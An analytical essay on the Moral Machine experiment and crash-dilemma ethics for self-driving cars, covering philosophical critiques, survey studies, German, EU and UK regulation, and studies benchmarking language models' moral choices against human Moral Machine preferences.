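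*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by De Freitas, Anthony and George Alvarez, says that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and dismisses arguments from crash dilemmas as "too contrived to be of practical use". Keeling tests this view with a dilemma in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

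This is a good argument against the view that only harm matters, but De Freitas and his co-authors called avoiding harm the main safety goal, not the only moral consideration. They could agree that the car shouldn't ram anybody and still deny that such cases help engineers.

Keeling's defence is also too narrow to fully justify the Moral Machine. It supports comparing a few carefully matched cases to find which features matter, and then discussing those features with engineers. Keeling accepts that the critics have a decisive objection to algorithms that take dilemmas as inputs and return instructions for the car, because a car would lack the information these algorithms require and engineers mostly don't build driving software from explicit rules. The voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues is an algorithm of this kind.

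The Moral Machine data may still be informative if used in Keeling's way. Philippa Foot held that the driver of a runaway trolley kills somebody on either track, whereas a surgeon who refuses to take one patient's organs lets five others die. A self-driving car is in the driver's position, since it kills whomever it hits. If respondents saw it that way, they had little reason to care whether the car stayed on course or swerved, which would fit the tiny effect of 0.06. The data can't confirm this explanation, but looking for such explanations is a better use of them than looking up a verdict for a particular crash.

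Nyholm now views the comparison between crash dilemmas and real crashes more favorably than he did when writing with Smids. He considers it useful even where it fails, because spelling out the differences shows what matters in real crashes. That seems true, but it doesn't support programming cars with people's answers to the dilemmas.

### General policies and the statistical trolley problem

Nyholm and Smids argue that the morally important decision comes long before the crash. In a trolley case, one person must choose on the spot, whereas the makers of a self-driving car can plan for months, consult other people and consider many features of a situation. This difference matters for survey data because time pressure changed people's choices in the experiment by Frank and colleagues.

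People who plan in advance how a car should respond can also accept a verdict about the trolley case without applying it to the car. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even if a bystander should divert the trolley, a car should not swerve unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are divided between road users, which the trolley case leaves out.

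Himmelreich would rather study ordinary driving, such as how fast to approach a crossing when parked cars block the view. Driving more slowly makes pedestrians safer but holds up traffic. A manufacturer's choice has much more effect than one driver's habits because it applies to every car running its software, at every crossing.

The Moral Machine team has used this point to defend itself. Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) quotes the psychologist Azim Shariff, one of the team, on a car driving between a truck and a bicycle lane. If the car always keeps slightly closer to the bicycles, it may hit fewer vehicles and more cyclists. No single trip looks like a dilemma, but over billions of trips the car's position helps determine who dies, which Shariff calls the statistical trolley problem.

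The table shows how it could work for an invented fleet that passes between trucks and cyclists 10 billion times a year.

| Usual position | Vehicle occupants killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the trucks | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Middle of the lane | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Closer to the bicycle lane | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Moving a car from the middle of its lane towards the bicycle lane raises the chance of killing a cyclist by one in a billion per pass, which nobody would notice. Over a year, it saves 20 occupants and kills 10 more cyclists. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would make the move, but someone would refuse if they thought a cyclist's death was more than twice as bad as an occupant's, perhaps because cyclists bear the danger of cars without getting the benefit.

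The replies to the realism objection are right on one important point, that engineers make choices that shift deaths between groups, even if no car ever picks a victim. Hölzer likewise warns that a system may reduce crashes overall by moving risk from people in cars to people outside them.

Dilemma choices may still not be enough to set the lane position. In the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, a further pedestrian counted about as much as a further passenger, but respondents needed more than four passengers to be saved to justify killing the first pedestrian. If the same holds for cyclists, the car should move towards the bicycle lane under the first finding but not under the second. The second applies if respondents wanted to protect people outside the car, and the first if they disliked swerving, since no car swerves here. The Moral Machine is even less help because its preference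 for pedestrians over passengers was weak and depended on the mix of respondents.

The statistical view also weakens the argument about recognition. Himmelreich notes that in American law, the damages for a death depend partly on the victim's lost income. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its liability would therefore have reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. This would protect executives more than homeless people, even if the cars could not distinguish between them.

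### Asking about risk

If cars distribute risk, researchers can ask people about risk directly, as Krügel and a colleague did in a representative survey in Germany that measured which driving manoeuvres people preferred. These preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. This may ease the conflict over buying such cars, since a person who would never buy a car that might sacrifice their life could still accept a slightly higher risk to protect a cyclist.

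A trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path, could use preferences of this kind. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a 4% chance of dying and the passengers no risk. Another gives each of three passengers a 2% chance and the cyclist none. The first path has fewer expected deaths, 0.04 against 0.06, but the second puts nobody at more than 2% risk. Under a rule by the philosopher Derek Leben, which Keeling describes, the car would take the second path because it gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival.

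A planner could also compromise between the two aims by giving each path a penalty:

penalty = expected deaths + *k* × highest individual risk

With *k* = 0, the planner minimises deaths and picks the first path. The penalties are equal at *k* = 1, and at higher values the planner protects the worst-off person and picks the second. The public could reasonably have a view about *k*, but Moral Machine choices cannot reveal it because everyone in those dilemmas had a risk of either 0% or 100%. Keeling's worry about knowledge applies to this planner too, since a car may not estimate survival chances accurately enough to compare 2% with 4%.

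### Everyday traffic

Some researchers have replaced crash dilemmas with realistic traffic scenarios. North Carolina State University's *Ditching the trolley problem* (2023) presents work by Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević, who argue that trolley cases are a poor way to study judgements about traffic, partly because they leave out the character of the people involved. In their model, people judge an agent's character or intentions, the deed and its consequences. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may seem less blameworthy when rushing to a hospital than when showing off, even if nobody gets hurt either time.

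Dubljević and other colleagues later tested such scenarios on 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* reports that utilitarians, people who put moral rules first and people who put virtue first reached the same conclusions about driving. Dubljević takes this to mean that the findings generalise and could help train cars.

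The agreement is interesting because these schools are known for disagreeing about trolley cases, but it may partly reflect the choice of scenarios. Utilitarians and rule-followers can easily agree that a careless driver who ignores a stop sign and hurts somebody has acted badly, but they are less likely to agree on how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. Agreement among philosophers is also weak evidence of what other people think, and the researchers plan to test broader populations next. It is also unclear how a judgement about a driver's character should guide a machine, which has no character.

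In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and another group of colleagues propose replacing the dilemmas with more practical test cases. These would still diagnose a car's behaviour, but would examine its common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road.

People's priorities seem to differ between crashes and ordinary driving. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) had 100 people rate how relevant 11 considerations were in life-or-death scenes and in everyday ones. Ratings differed significantly for four: physical harm, psychological harm, whether the car acts legally, and damage to the car. This counts against using weights from crashes for all driving.

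### The Dutch choice experiment

The same research group then asked people to make trade-offs in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed responses from 87. Each participant compared 24 pairs of possible actions by a car. A text table described both actions by six attributes. Participants could also choose neither action, which they did 3.4% of the time. The two actions in a pair always carried a similar level of danger: either no or minor injury for both, or serious injury or death for both.

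The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute with a logit model, in which a weight difference of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7. Afterwards, they asked which attributes a car should always or never consider. The table gives the largest weight differences they reported for the dangerous scenarios.

| Attribute | Difference in weight | Should always count | Should never count |
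|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's responsibility for the danger | 1.90 | 15% | 8% |
| Legality of the car's action | 1.87 | 13% | 21% |
| How much of life the victim has had | 1.77 | 10% | 12% |
| Physical harm (death or serious injury) | 1.15 | 100% | – |
| Environmental harm | 0.60 | 9% | 23% |
| Psychological harm (severe or moderate) | 0.55 | 21% | – |

All participants said that physical harm should always count, yet their choices gave more weight to responsibility, legality and age. The study's design explains much of this apparent conflict. The dangerous scenarios compared only death with serious injury, so the weight for physical harm leaves out the difference between being hurt and being safe. Many of the estimated weights were also closely correlated, which makes their exact sizes unreliable. Oddly, participants seemed more reluctant to harm people who had lived part of their lives than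 people who had barely begun, but this may be chance.

Gros and colleagues also see a gap between principle and practice on age, since participants often called using it ethically problematic but still did so. The conflict seems milder than that, because only 10% said that age should always count and 12% that it never should. Most people may have thought it relevant in some cases.

The researchers' simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices that had not been used to fit it, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement between participants limits the accuracy of any such model, because one set of weights gives the same prediction for everybody. The researchers' measure of agreement was 0.29, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two options were about equally popular overall, that implies a maximum accuracy of roughly 77%.

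Where the Dutch experiment's results overlap with the Moral Machine's, they agree in direction. Participants favoured younger people and were more willing to harm those who had caused the danger, much as Moral Machine visitors were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers. The Dutch experiment also included considerations that the Moral Machine left out, such as whether the car itself breaks the law. But it only partly answers the objection that crash dilemmas are unrealistic, because participants still chose between outcomes that were certain.

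## Whether public preferences should set the rule

Better surveys could fix many of the faults described so far. Researchers could ask a representative sample about realistic risks, offer every answer people might want to give, and check that the results stay the same when the wording changes. They would then know what the public prefers, but not whether cars should follow those preferences. A survey can't show that a preference is right, or that it is fair to impose it on everyone who uses the road.

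### The acceptance argument

The Moral Machine team has a practical reason for asking the public. Awad and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving cars will bring large benefits, but only if people buy them and tolerate them on the roads.
2. People will do neither if they find the cars' ethical rules unacceptable.
3. So policymakers who want the benefits need to know which rules people would accept.

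Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers should know what the public prefers but may decide against the majority. They write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Members of the team are more explicit in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, where they oppose turning the data directly into policy or handing it to engineers. They suggest that policymakers could use it to break a tie when experts disagree, or to prepare an explanation for a rule that the public will dislike.

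The team has not always been so cautious. In the 2018 paper, it also looked forward to communities deciding what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three of the paper's authors also helped to create the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues. Critics who accuse the project of deciding ethics by poll therefore have some evidence, though the team now defends a weaker position.

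The weaker position is hard to reject. One could argue that if ethicists agreed on the right rule, governments should persuade the public to accept it. *The Moral Psychology of AI* neither endorses nor rejects this argument, but notes that persuasion also requires knowing what people find acceptable.

The Moral Machine didn't measure whether people would accept cars that followed a given rule. In their 2020 reply to critics, Awad and colleagues wrote that some deaths are inevitable, but deaths that offend the public and derail the industry can be avoided. To avoid them, policymakers need to know which rules would make people refuse the cars. Someone who chose to save a child in the Moral Machine may still be willing to ride in a car that ignores age. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, and they may be right. But De Freitas and Cikara found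 outrage at cars programmed to kill members of any particular social group, so a car that targeted pensioners could cause a backlash too.

People also accept different rules as citizens and as customers. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes earlier research by the Moral Machine group, with about 2,000 responses, in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families at 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. They were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

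Savulescu and colleagues conclude that owners shouldn't choose their own settings, because each would protect their own family, which would leave everyone less safe. They think a government should set the rule and, if buyers resist, use incentives or even compulsion. That weakens the second premise, because a government that can make an unpopular rule work has less need to follow public preferences.

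Furey and Hill (2020) use the acceptance argument against the project in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. If acceptance is so important, they argue, it seems unwise to show millions of people pictures of cars killing pedestrians. The Moral Machine team has tested whether the dilemmas worsen attitudes to self-driving cars, both by comparing people who already knew such dilemmas with people who didn't and by showing the dilemmas to people for the first time. It found no statistical evidence of this effect.

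### Popular answers and right answers

A stronger claim is that public preferences show what a car ought to do. LaCroix finds this assumption in research that uses dilemmas as a benchmark, which is a dataset with a measure of how well a system performs on it. An image recognition dataset contains pictures with correct labels, whereas the "correct" answer in the Moral Machine is the one that most visitors chose. A high score therefore shows that a system agrees with the majority, which is evidence that it acts ethically only if the majority is right. LaCroix objects that this research uses survey data as a substitute for moral facts, and calls the use of dilemmas to verify a machine's ethics a category mistake.

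A system that always spared executives over homeless people would agree with about 67.5% of the relevant Moral Machine decisions, the highest score possible for a rule based on social status alone. A system that ignored status would agree with about half. A benchmark based on these decisions would therefore rank the first system higher, even though visitors most often set the status slider to equal treatment.

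*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar point about Noothigattu and colleagues, who wrote that their system can make "credible decisions" but never equated credible decisions with ethical ones. It also considers the argument that the system's choices are ethical because they maximise utility. This argument requires utilitarianism to be true, which no survey can establish. It also requires the weights to measure how much each outcome matters to people, and Moral Machine weights don't measure that.

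According to LaCroix, the philosopher Hubert Etienne objects that such projects rely on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that opinions about dilemmas may be volatile. In *When AI ethics goes astray*, Etienne calls computational social choice, the field behind the voting system, a great danger to democracies.

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Colin Klein argue in The Conversation (2018) that how to handle moral disagreement is itself a moral question, and that the democratic answer is for people to give each other reasons. The Moral Machine recorded what people chose but not why. If a human driver killed somebody and said that most people would have done the same, few would accept that as a justification. Lazar and Klein also want machines to follow people's best judgements, which may differ from their first ones.

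The bioethicist John Harris, the most hostile critic of the Moral Machine, compares the project in *The Immoral Machine* (2019) to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that this assumes a single moral truth for everyone, which is more controversial than Harris allows. If morality depends on a community's beliefs and practices, those beliefs are part of what makes a moral judgement true. Paulo and colleagues also cite the political philosopher David Miller, who thinks a theory of justice should partly fit what ordinary people believe about justice. But even a relativist would have to distinguish a community's moral standards from its members' quick reactions to pictures.

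Savulescu and colleagues defend giving weight to the public's moral intuitions without appealing to relativism. Most moral theories rely on intuitions about cases, in practice those of a few philosophers. Experiments have found that philosophers' judgements, like other people's, shift with how a case is framed. If intuitions count at all, it is hard to see why only philosophers' should. An intuition that people share across cultures may deserve extra trust, unless it comes from prejudice.

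This is a good reason to treat public opinion as evidence, but not to use it as a benchmark. Other considerations can outweigh evidence, whereas a system scored by agreement with the majority loses marks for giving the right answer when the majority is wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people once almost universally believed that women should be subordinate to men.

### One choice and a rule for every car

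In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019) argues that the Moral Machine's question was the wrong one, so better answers to it wouldn't help. A car's algorithm is a policy, because it applies wherever the cars drive, and Jaques argues that whether a policy is just depends on the pattern of advantage and disadvantage it creates over many cases. Someone judging a single crash can't see that pattern, so on this view even a unanimous verdict on the crash doesn't justify the policy.

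Jaques's main example is a supermarket car park where cars always spare children rather than older people. Children could run around safely, while older people would almost certainly be run over and would lose access to a public place. If cars instead had to avoid pedestrians in the road even by swerving onto the pavement, everybody would be safer walking in the road. A rule that spared only people who cross legally would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

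The car park example is exaggerated, since cars there move slowly enough to stop. Suppose that in a country with 10 million older people, cars face 20 unavoidable choices a year between an older and a younger person. Cars that ignored age would kill about 10 older people, and cars that always spared the young would kill 20. The difference is one extra death a year per million older people, a risk too small to stop almost anyone from going to the shops. The effect could be much larger if a preference for children also influenced how cars brake and position themselves on ordinary trips. Some people may object to an official ranking of lives however small the risk.

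Jaques instead proposes changing the circumstances that lead to such choices, for example with better-placed crossings, guardrails and clear sightlines. For the crashes that remain, Jaques suggests the right rule might leave the outcome to chance. That seems sensible, but it doesn't show that public opinion is irrelevant. Researchers can ask people about policies directly, as Bigman and Gray did, and could first describe the likely effects on each group.

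In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge an act differently from the programming of that act. They asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four agents.

| Agent judged | Should divert the train | Diverting is permissible |
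|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A robot described as programmed by engineers | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 65.3% | 62.9% |

People were 13 percentage points less likely to want engineers to program the sacrifice than to want a robot to make it. The 8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So a survey about what a robot should do may overstate support for programming it that way, though about two thirds still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice.

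The result doesn't fully test Jaques's argument. Mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered support by 10 points, so participants may have been reacting to the reminder of human responsibility. Nobody asked them to consider the rule's effects across many mines.

The study also found that people can give different answers when asked what someone should do and what is morally permissible. Of the 715 participants who thought the agent should divert the train, 89 (12%) also called this morally impermissible. A legislator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between the two answers.

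### The law and equal claims to life

Harris attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team: find out what the public prefers, use this to claim popular acceptance, presume that public agreement makes a policy morally permissible, and conclude that cars may be programmed to kill people outside them to save those inside. Harris rejects all four steps. The third is the weakest, but the team doesn't rely on it in its cautious statements, where it treats agreement as useful information rather than permission.

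Harris also objects on legal grounds. English law has traditionally not allowed necessity as a defence to murder. In 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a dying cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. If the sailors had no right to kill an innocent person to save three, Harris sees no reason to let a car do so, whatever the public prefers.

Paulo and colleagues answer that legislatures can change the law, within the limits of constitutional rights, and that public opinion can properly influence them. They add that English law is less absolute than Harris suggests. In 2000, a court allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins, knowing the operation would kill the weaker one. Harris acknowledges that the court accepted necessity, but notes that it limited the ruling to that case.

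They also point to German law, which may excuse people who kill to save their own lives. The killing remains illegal but goes unpunished, because the law can't demand that people sacrifice themselves. This supports their case less than it seems to, since an engineer writing software is in no danger. Paulo and colleagues describe a conservative reading in which the excuse covers only a decision by the person whose life is at stake.

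Their better reply is that the old cases concern people acting in an emergency, whereas a government can set rules for self-driving cars in advance. Suppose a car will kill two people unless it swerves and kills only one of them. Forbidding the car to choose would keep lawmakers blameless, but one more person would die. Paulo and colleagues suggest that European states' duty to protect life might even oblige them to permit the choice. Harris is right that a survey result can't make an illegal killing lawful, but existing law doesn't settle what a new law for cars should be.

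Harris also objects on grounds of equality. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* summarises Harris's view on medical resources as being that people want the best chance of the longest and best life for themselves, and that justice requires treating those claims equally. In a crash, this would mean that a pensioner's claim to go on living is as strong as a child's, even if most people would prefer to save the child.

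Yet Harris also proposed the "fair innings" argument, which says that resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable span of life, around 70 years when Harris first wrote about it. On that view, a 10-year-old still has a claim to those years, while an 80-year-old has already had them. People who believe in equality can therefore disagree about whether age should count, which makes it harder to dismiss a public preference for the young as mere prejudice.

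### Testing preferences against reasons

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method for deciding which public preferences deserve influence. They adapt it from reflective equilibrium, an approach that the philosopher John Rawls developed, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Their version, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, starts from the judgements of the public and aims at a policy instead of a complete moral theory. It works in four steps:

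1. Researchers collect public preferences and screen out those that come from bias, mood, misunderstanding or the wording of a question.
2. Citizens discuss the issue in juries or assemblies, where this is feasible, to clarify what they think and why.
3. Policymakers and experts compare the screened preferences with the main ethical theories and with shared principles.
4. The resulting policy goes through the normal democratic process.

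A public preference gains authority as more moral theories support it, because more people have reason to accept a policy that several theories can justify. If nearly all reasonable theories reject a preference, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is. When the theories disagree, public opinion should carry more weight, although Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for such cases.

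Savulescu and colleagues apply the method using utilitarianism, contractualism and Kantian ethics. In Rawls's version of contractualism, the right rule is the one people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. The Kantian view forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Savulescu and colleagues also consider disability, which the Moral Machine didn't study.

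| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Saving the young | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Large gaps might count |
| Saving women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Saving people without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for the most severe disabilities | Against | Unresolved |

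The qualification about age comes from a study in which people chose which of two infants should get scarce intensive care. Participants favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference in lifespan was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss when it was small, such as 40 years against 41. But when the choice was between saving five lives and saving one, 107 of 109 participants saved the five rather than toss a coin.

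The conclusion about gender is less secure than it appears in the table. In most countries, women live several years longer than men on average. A utilitarian who favours the young because they have more life ahead therefore has the same reason, though a weaker one, to favour a woman over a man of her age. Savulescu and colleagues treat the two lives as having broadly equal future value, which is justified only if small differences don't count.

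The method also depends on strict screening. Savulescu and colleagues want preferences that don't change with irrelevant details of presentation, drawn from a representative sample of people who have had time to reflect. They still accept the Moral Machine data as reasonably robust, mainly because the sample was huge and every demographic group had preferences in the same direction. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) took the opposite view in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

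The sceptics have the better case on age by the method's own standards, because most of the support for saving children disappeared when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment. A majority still chose to save more lives when given the same option, so the case for letting that preference pass the first step is much stronger.

Paulo and colleagues defend a similar middle position with fewer formal steps. They think a majority's moral preferences should count, but that governments need grounds for dismissing some of them, such as a conflict with constitutional rights or a dubious reason for sacrificing a minority. They imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting that cars should save the elderly. The vote would show little about morality, because the majority would be protecting itself.

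Self-interest doesn't seem to fully explain the preference for saving the young in the Moral Machine. Its visitors were mostly young adults, but older respondents also leaned towards saving the young. Paulo and Kirchmair have since published a book on regulating these dilemmas, with a subtitle that includes the phrase "why your opinion matters". Hölzer discusses the book.

Both approaches give a good deal of power to whoever does the filtering, because someone has to choose the theories and a different selection could change the result. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu) compares collective reflective equilibrium with a referendum. A referendum gives everyone a direct vote but often produces a coarse result that leaves out people's reasons. Collective reflective equilibrium may soon get more practical testing.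 Bauer (2026) reports that a national research programme in Singapore, named after the method and partly led by Savulescu, covers AI as well as medicine.

### The German code and later law

In Germany, experts set rules for automated driving without first polling the public. A government ethics commission published a code in 2017, and a year later Awad and colleagues described it as the only official guidance of its kind. Rules 7 and 9 are the most relevant.

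| Issue | German code | Public preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Rule 7 gives human life priority | Strongly agree |
| More or fewer people | Rule 9 leaves open general programming to reduce injuries, but bans offsetting victims against one another | Favour saving more people |
| Age | Rule 9 bans any distinction | Choices and sliders favour the young, but answers vary when equality is an option |
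| Gender and fitness | Rule 9 bans any distinction | Choices lean towards women and fit people, but most people want equal treatment when asked |

The real conflict is therefore about age, because on gender and fitness rule 9 matches what people say they want, even though it conflicts with their choices in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues argue that a government which gives children no special status must explain why and prepare for the reaction, but they don't argue that Germany should have followed the public on age. Jaques's and Harris's arguments support the ban, while collective reflective equilibrium might allow an exception for large differences in age.

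On numbers, the code is less contradictory than Behavioral Scientist suggests. The magazine says the code recommends both reducing injuries and not offsetting victims, and suggests that public preferences could break the tie. But Awad and colleagues' own paper says the code only leaves the first option open. The two parts can also be compatible, because a manufacturer can make injuries less frequent across all crashes, before anybody knows who the victims will be, without programming a car to kill one particular person to save others. The code doesn't clearly settle what a car should do when it is heading for five people and could swerve into one, so a tie-breaker would be useful there.

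Rule 9 also forbids the people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who aren't involved. Awad and colleagues think this may not carry over to other countries, because people in poorer countries and in those with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers. That is evidence about where the rule would be popular, but it doesn't show that bystanders in those countries have less right to protection.

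Germany put part of the code into law in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't specify whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Paulo and colleagues still called Germany's regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous in 2024.

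The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. They also forbid manufacturers to put the protection of people inside the car above that of people outside it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not list personal characteristics that a car must ignore in a crash.

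A manufacturer that wants approval under the German or EU rules therefore can't program its cars to favour the young, however many people want it to. Those people would have to persuade legislators to change the law, and a survey could serve only as one piece of evidence.

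## Moral Machine data as a test of language models

Researchers also use the Moral Machine data to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe crashes to a model, record whom it chooses to spare, and measure how far its choices differ from the human visitors' choices. LaCroix's objection to benchmarks applies here too, because the target is still the visitors' average, whether or not that average is morally sound.

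### How far a model is from people

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and later studies follow much the same procedure. A program generates 10,000 crash scenes by varying the nine Moral Machine factors. The model reads each scene and picks one of two outcomes. From its answers, the researcher calculates nine AMCEs, each showing how much a factor changes the chance of being spared, and compares them with the nine human ones:

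D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* is the model's weight for a factor and *h* is the human weight. *D* is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, so a model whose nine weights match the visitors' averages scores 0.

Suppose the test used only the number of lives, age and social status.

| | Number | Age | Status | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
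| Moral Machine visitors | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Model A matches the visitors exactly on number and age but ignores status, so its distance from them is √(0² + 0² + 0.35²) = 0.35. Model B gives number and age much less weight than the visitors did, but favours executives over homeless people exactly as strongly as they did. Its distance is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.28, so it counts as closer. Yet visitors most often set the status slider to equal treatment, which is what model A does.

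The human weights also give reference points for the full test. A model that ignored status, fitness and gender but otherwise matched people would score 0.40. A model that decided every case by tossing a coin would have nine weights of zero and score about 1.07.

The measure also penalises consistency. The human weight for saving people over pets is 0.58, probably in part because some visitors clicked carelessly. A model that always saved the people would have a weight of 1, which is as far from 0.58 as 0.16 is.

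### Larger models come closer

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 51 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Larger models' choices tended to be closer to people's, but the study included too few large models to establish how the distance changes with size.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, therefore tested 75 model configurations, among them versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT and Claude. They ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For GPT and Claude, whose makers don't publish the figure, Takemoto used outside estimates. Distance fell with size *S* according to a power law:

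D ∝ S^(−0.10)

With ten times as many parameters, the distance falls by about 21% (10^(−0.10) = 0.79). Halving it would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Release date explained no further variation once Takemoto controlled for size, though nearly all the models came from 2024 and 2025.

The simplest version of the fitted equation puts a typical model with 10 billion parameters at 1.11, one with 100 billion at 0.89 and one with a trillion at 0.71. By this measure, many small models are no closer to human preferences than random choices would be. A model can also score badly by applying a few human preferences too rigidly, so a bad score doesn't mean that it chooses at random.

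Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, and the difference was larger among small models. The equation that includes this effect implies that reasoning shortens the distance by about 20% at 10 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and that the advantage disappears at roughly 550 billion.

Takemoto describes the trend as a scaling of "moral judgment capabilities", but a smaller distance does not establish better moral judgment. The distance can fall because a model has learned to give weight to the number of lives or because it has picked up a bias against homeless people. Takemoto acknowledges that the metric captures only correspondence with the visitors' preferences, not with any universal moral standard.

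The trend may also depend on the measure used. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults on moral foundations such as care and loyalty. At every major provider, larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. The samples of questions and answers were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models are generally closer to people on moral questions.

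### One model, many personas

Giving a model a single distance means assuming that it has one set of preferences. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by adding a short instruction before each scene, such as telling the model that it was a conservative person and should answer like one. The study used 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, and compared the answers given under each persona with those of Moral Machine visitors who fit the same description.

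| Model | No persona | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, more than half the model's original distance from people. Most of the change concerned status, with the conservative persona favouring people of higher status and the progressive persona favouring people of lower status. Politics had made little difference among the human visitors.

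The progressive persona may have reproduced what progressives say about wealth rather than the choices they make in the Moral Machine. Language models learn from text, which contains far more political argument than records of split-second choices. If so, researchers who ask a model to imitate a group's choices could get the group's stated values instead.

### Robots in four countries

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) changed the question from whom to spare to whom a robot should help first. For example, a therapy robot could help three dementia patients or one, and a rehabilitation robot could treat a chief executive or a homeless patient. They wrote nine such scenarios about number, age and status, and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the languages of the United States, China, Japan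 and Mexico. They used four prompt styles and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

The audit measured whether a model's preferences were stronger in countries where Moral Machine visitors had stronger preferences. The score, Kendall's τ, is the number of country pairs in the same order for the model and the visitors minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. Four countries form six pairs, so four in the same order and two in the opposite order would give (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

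Across all 864 comparisons, τ was only 0.086. Mistral Large scored highest at 0.315, while GPT-4o scored 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 scored −0.051. Telling the models to reason step by step sometimes made the match worse. The only prompt that consistently improved the match also described local tendencies, which gave the models part of the answer.

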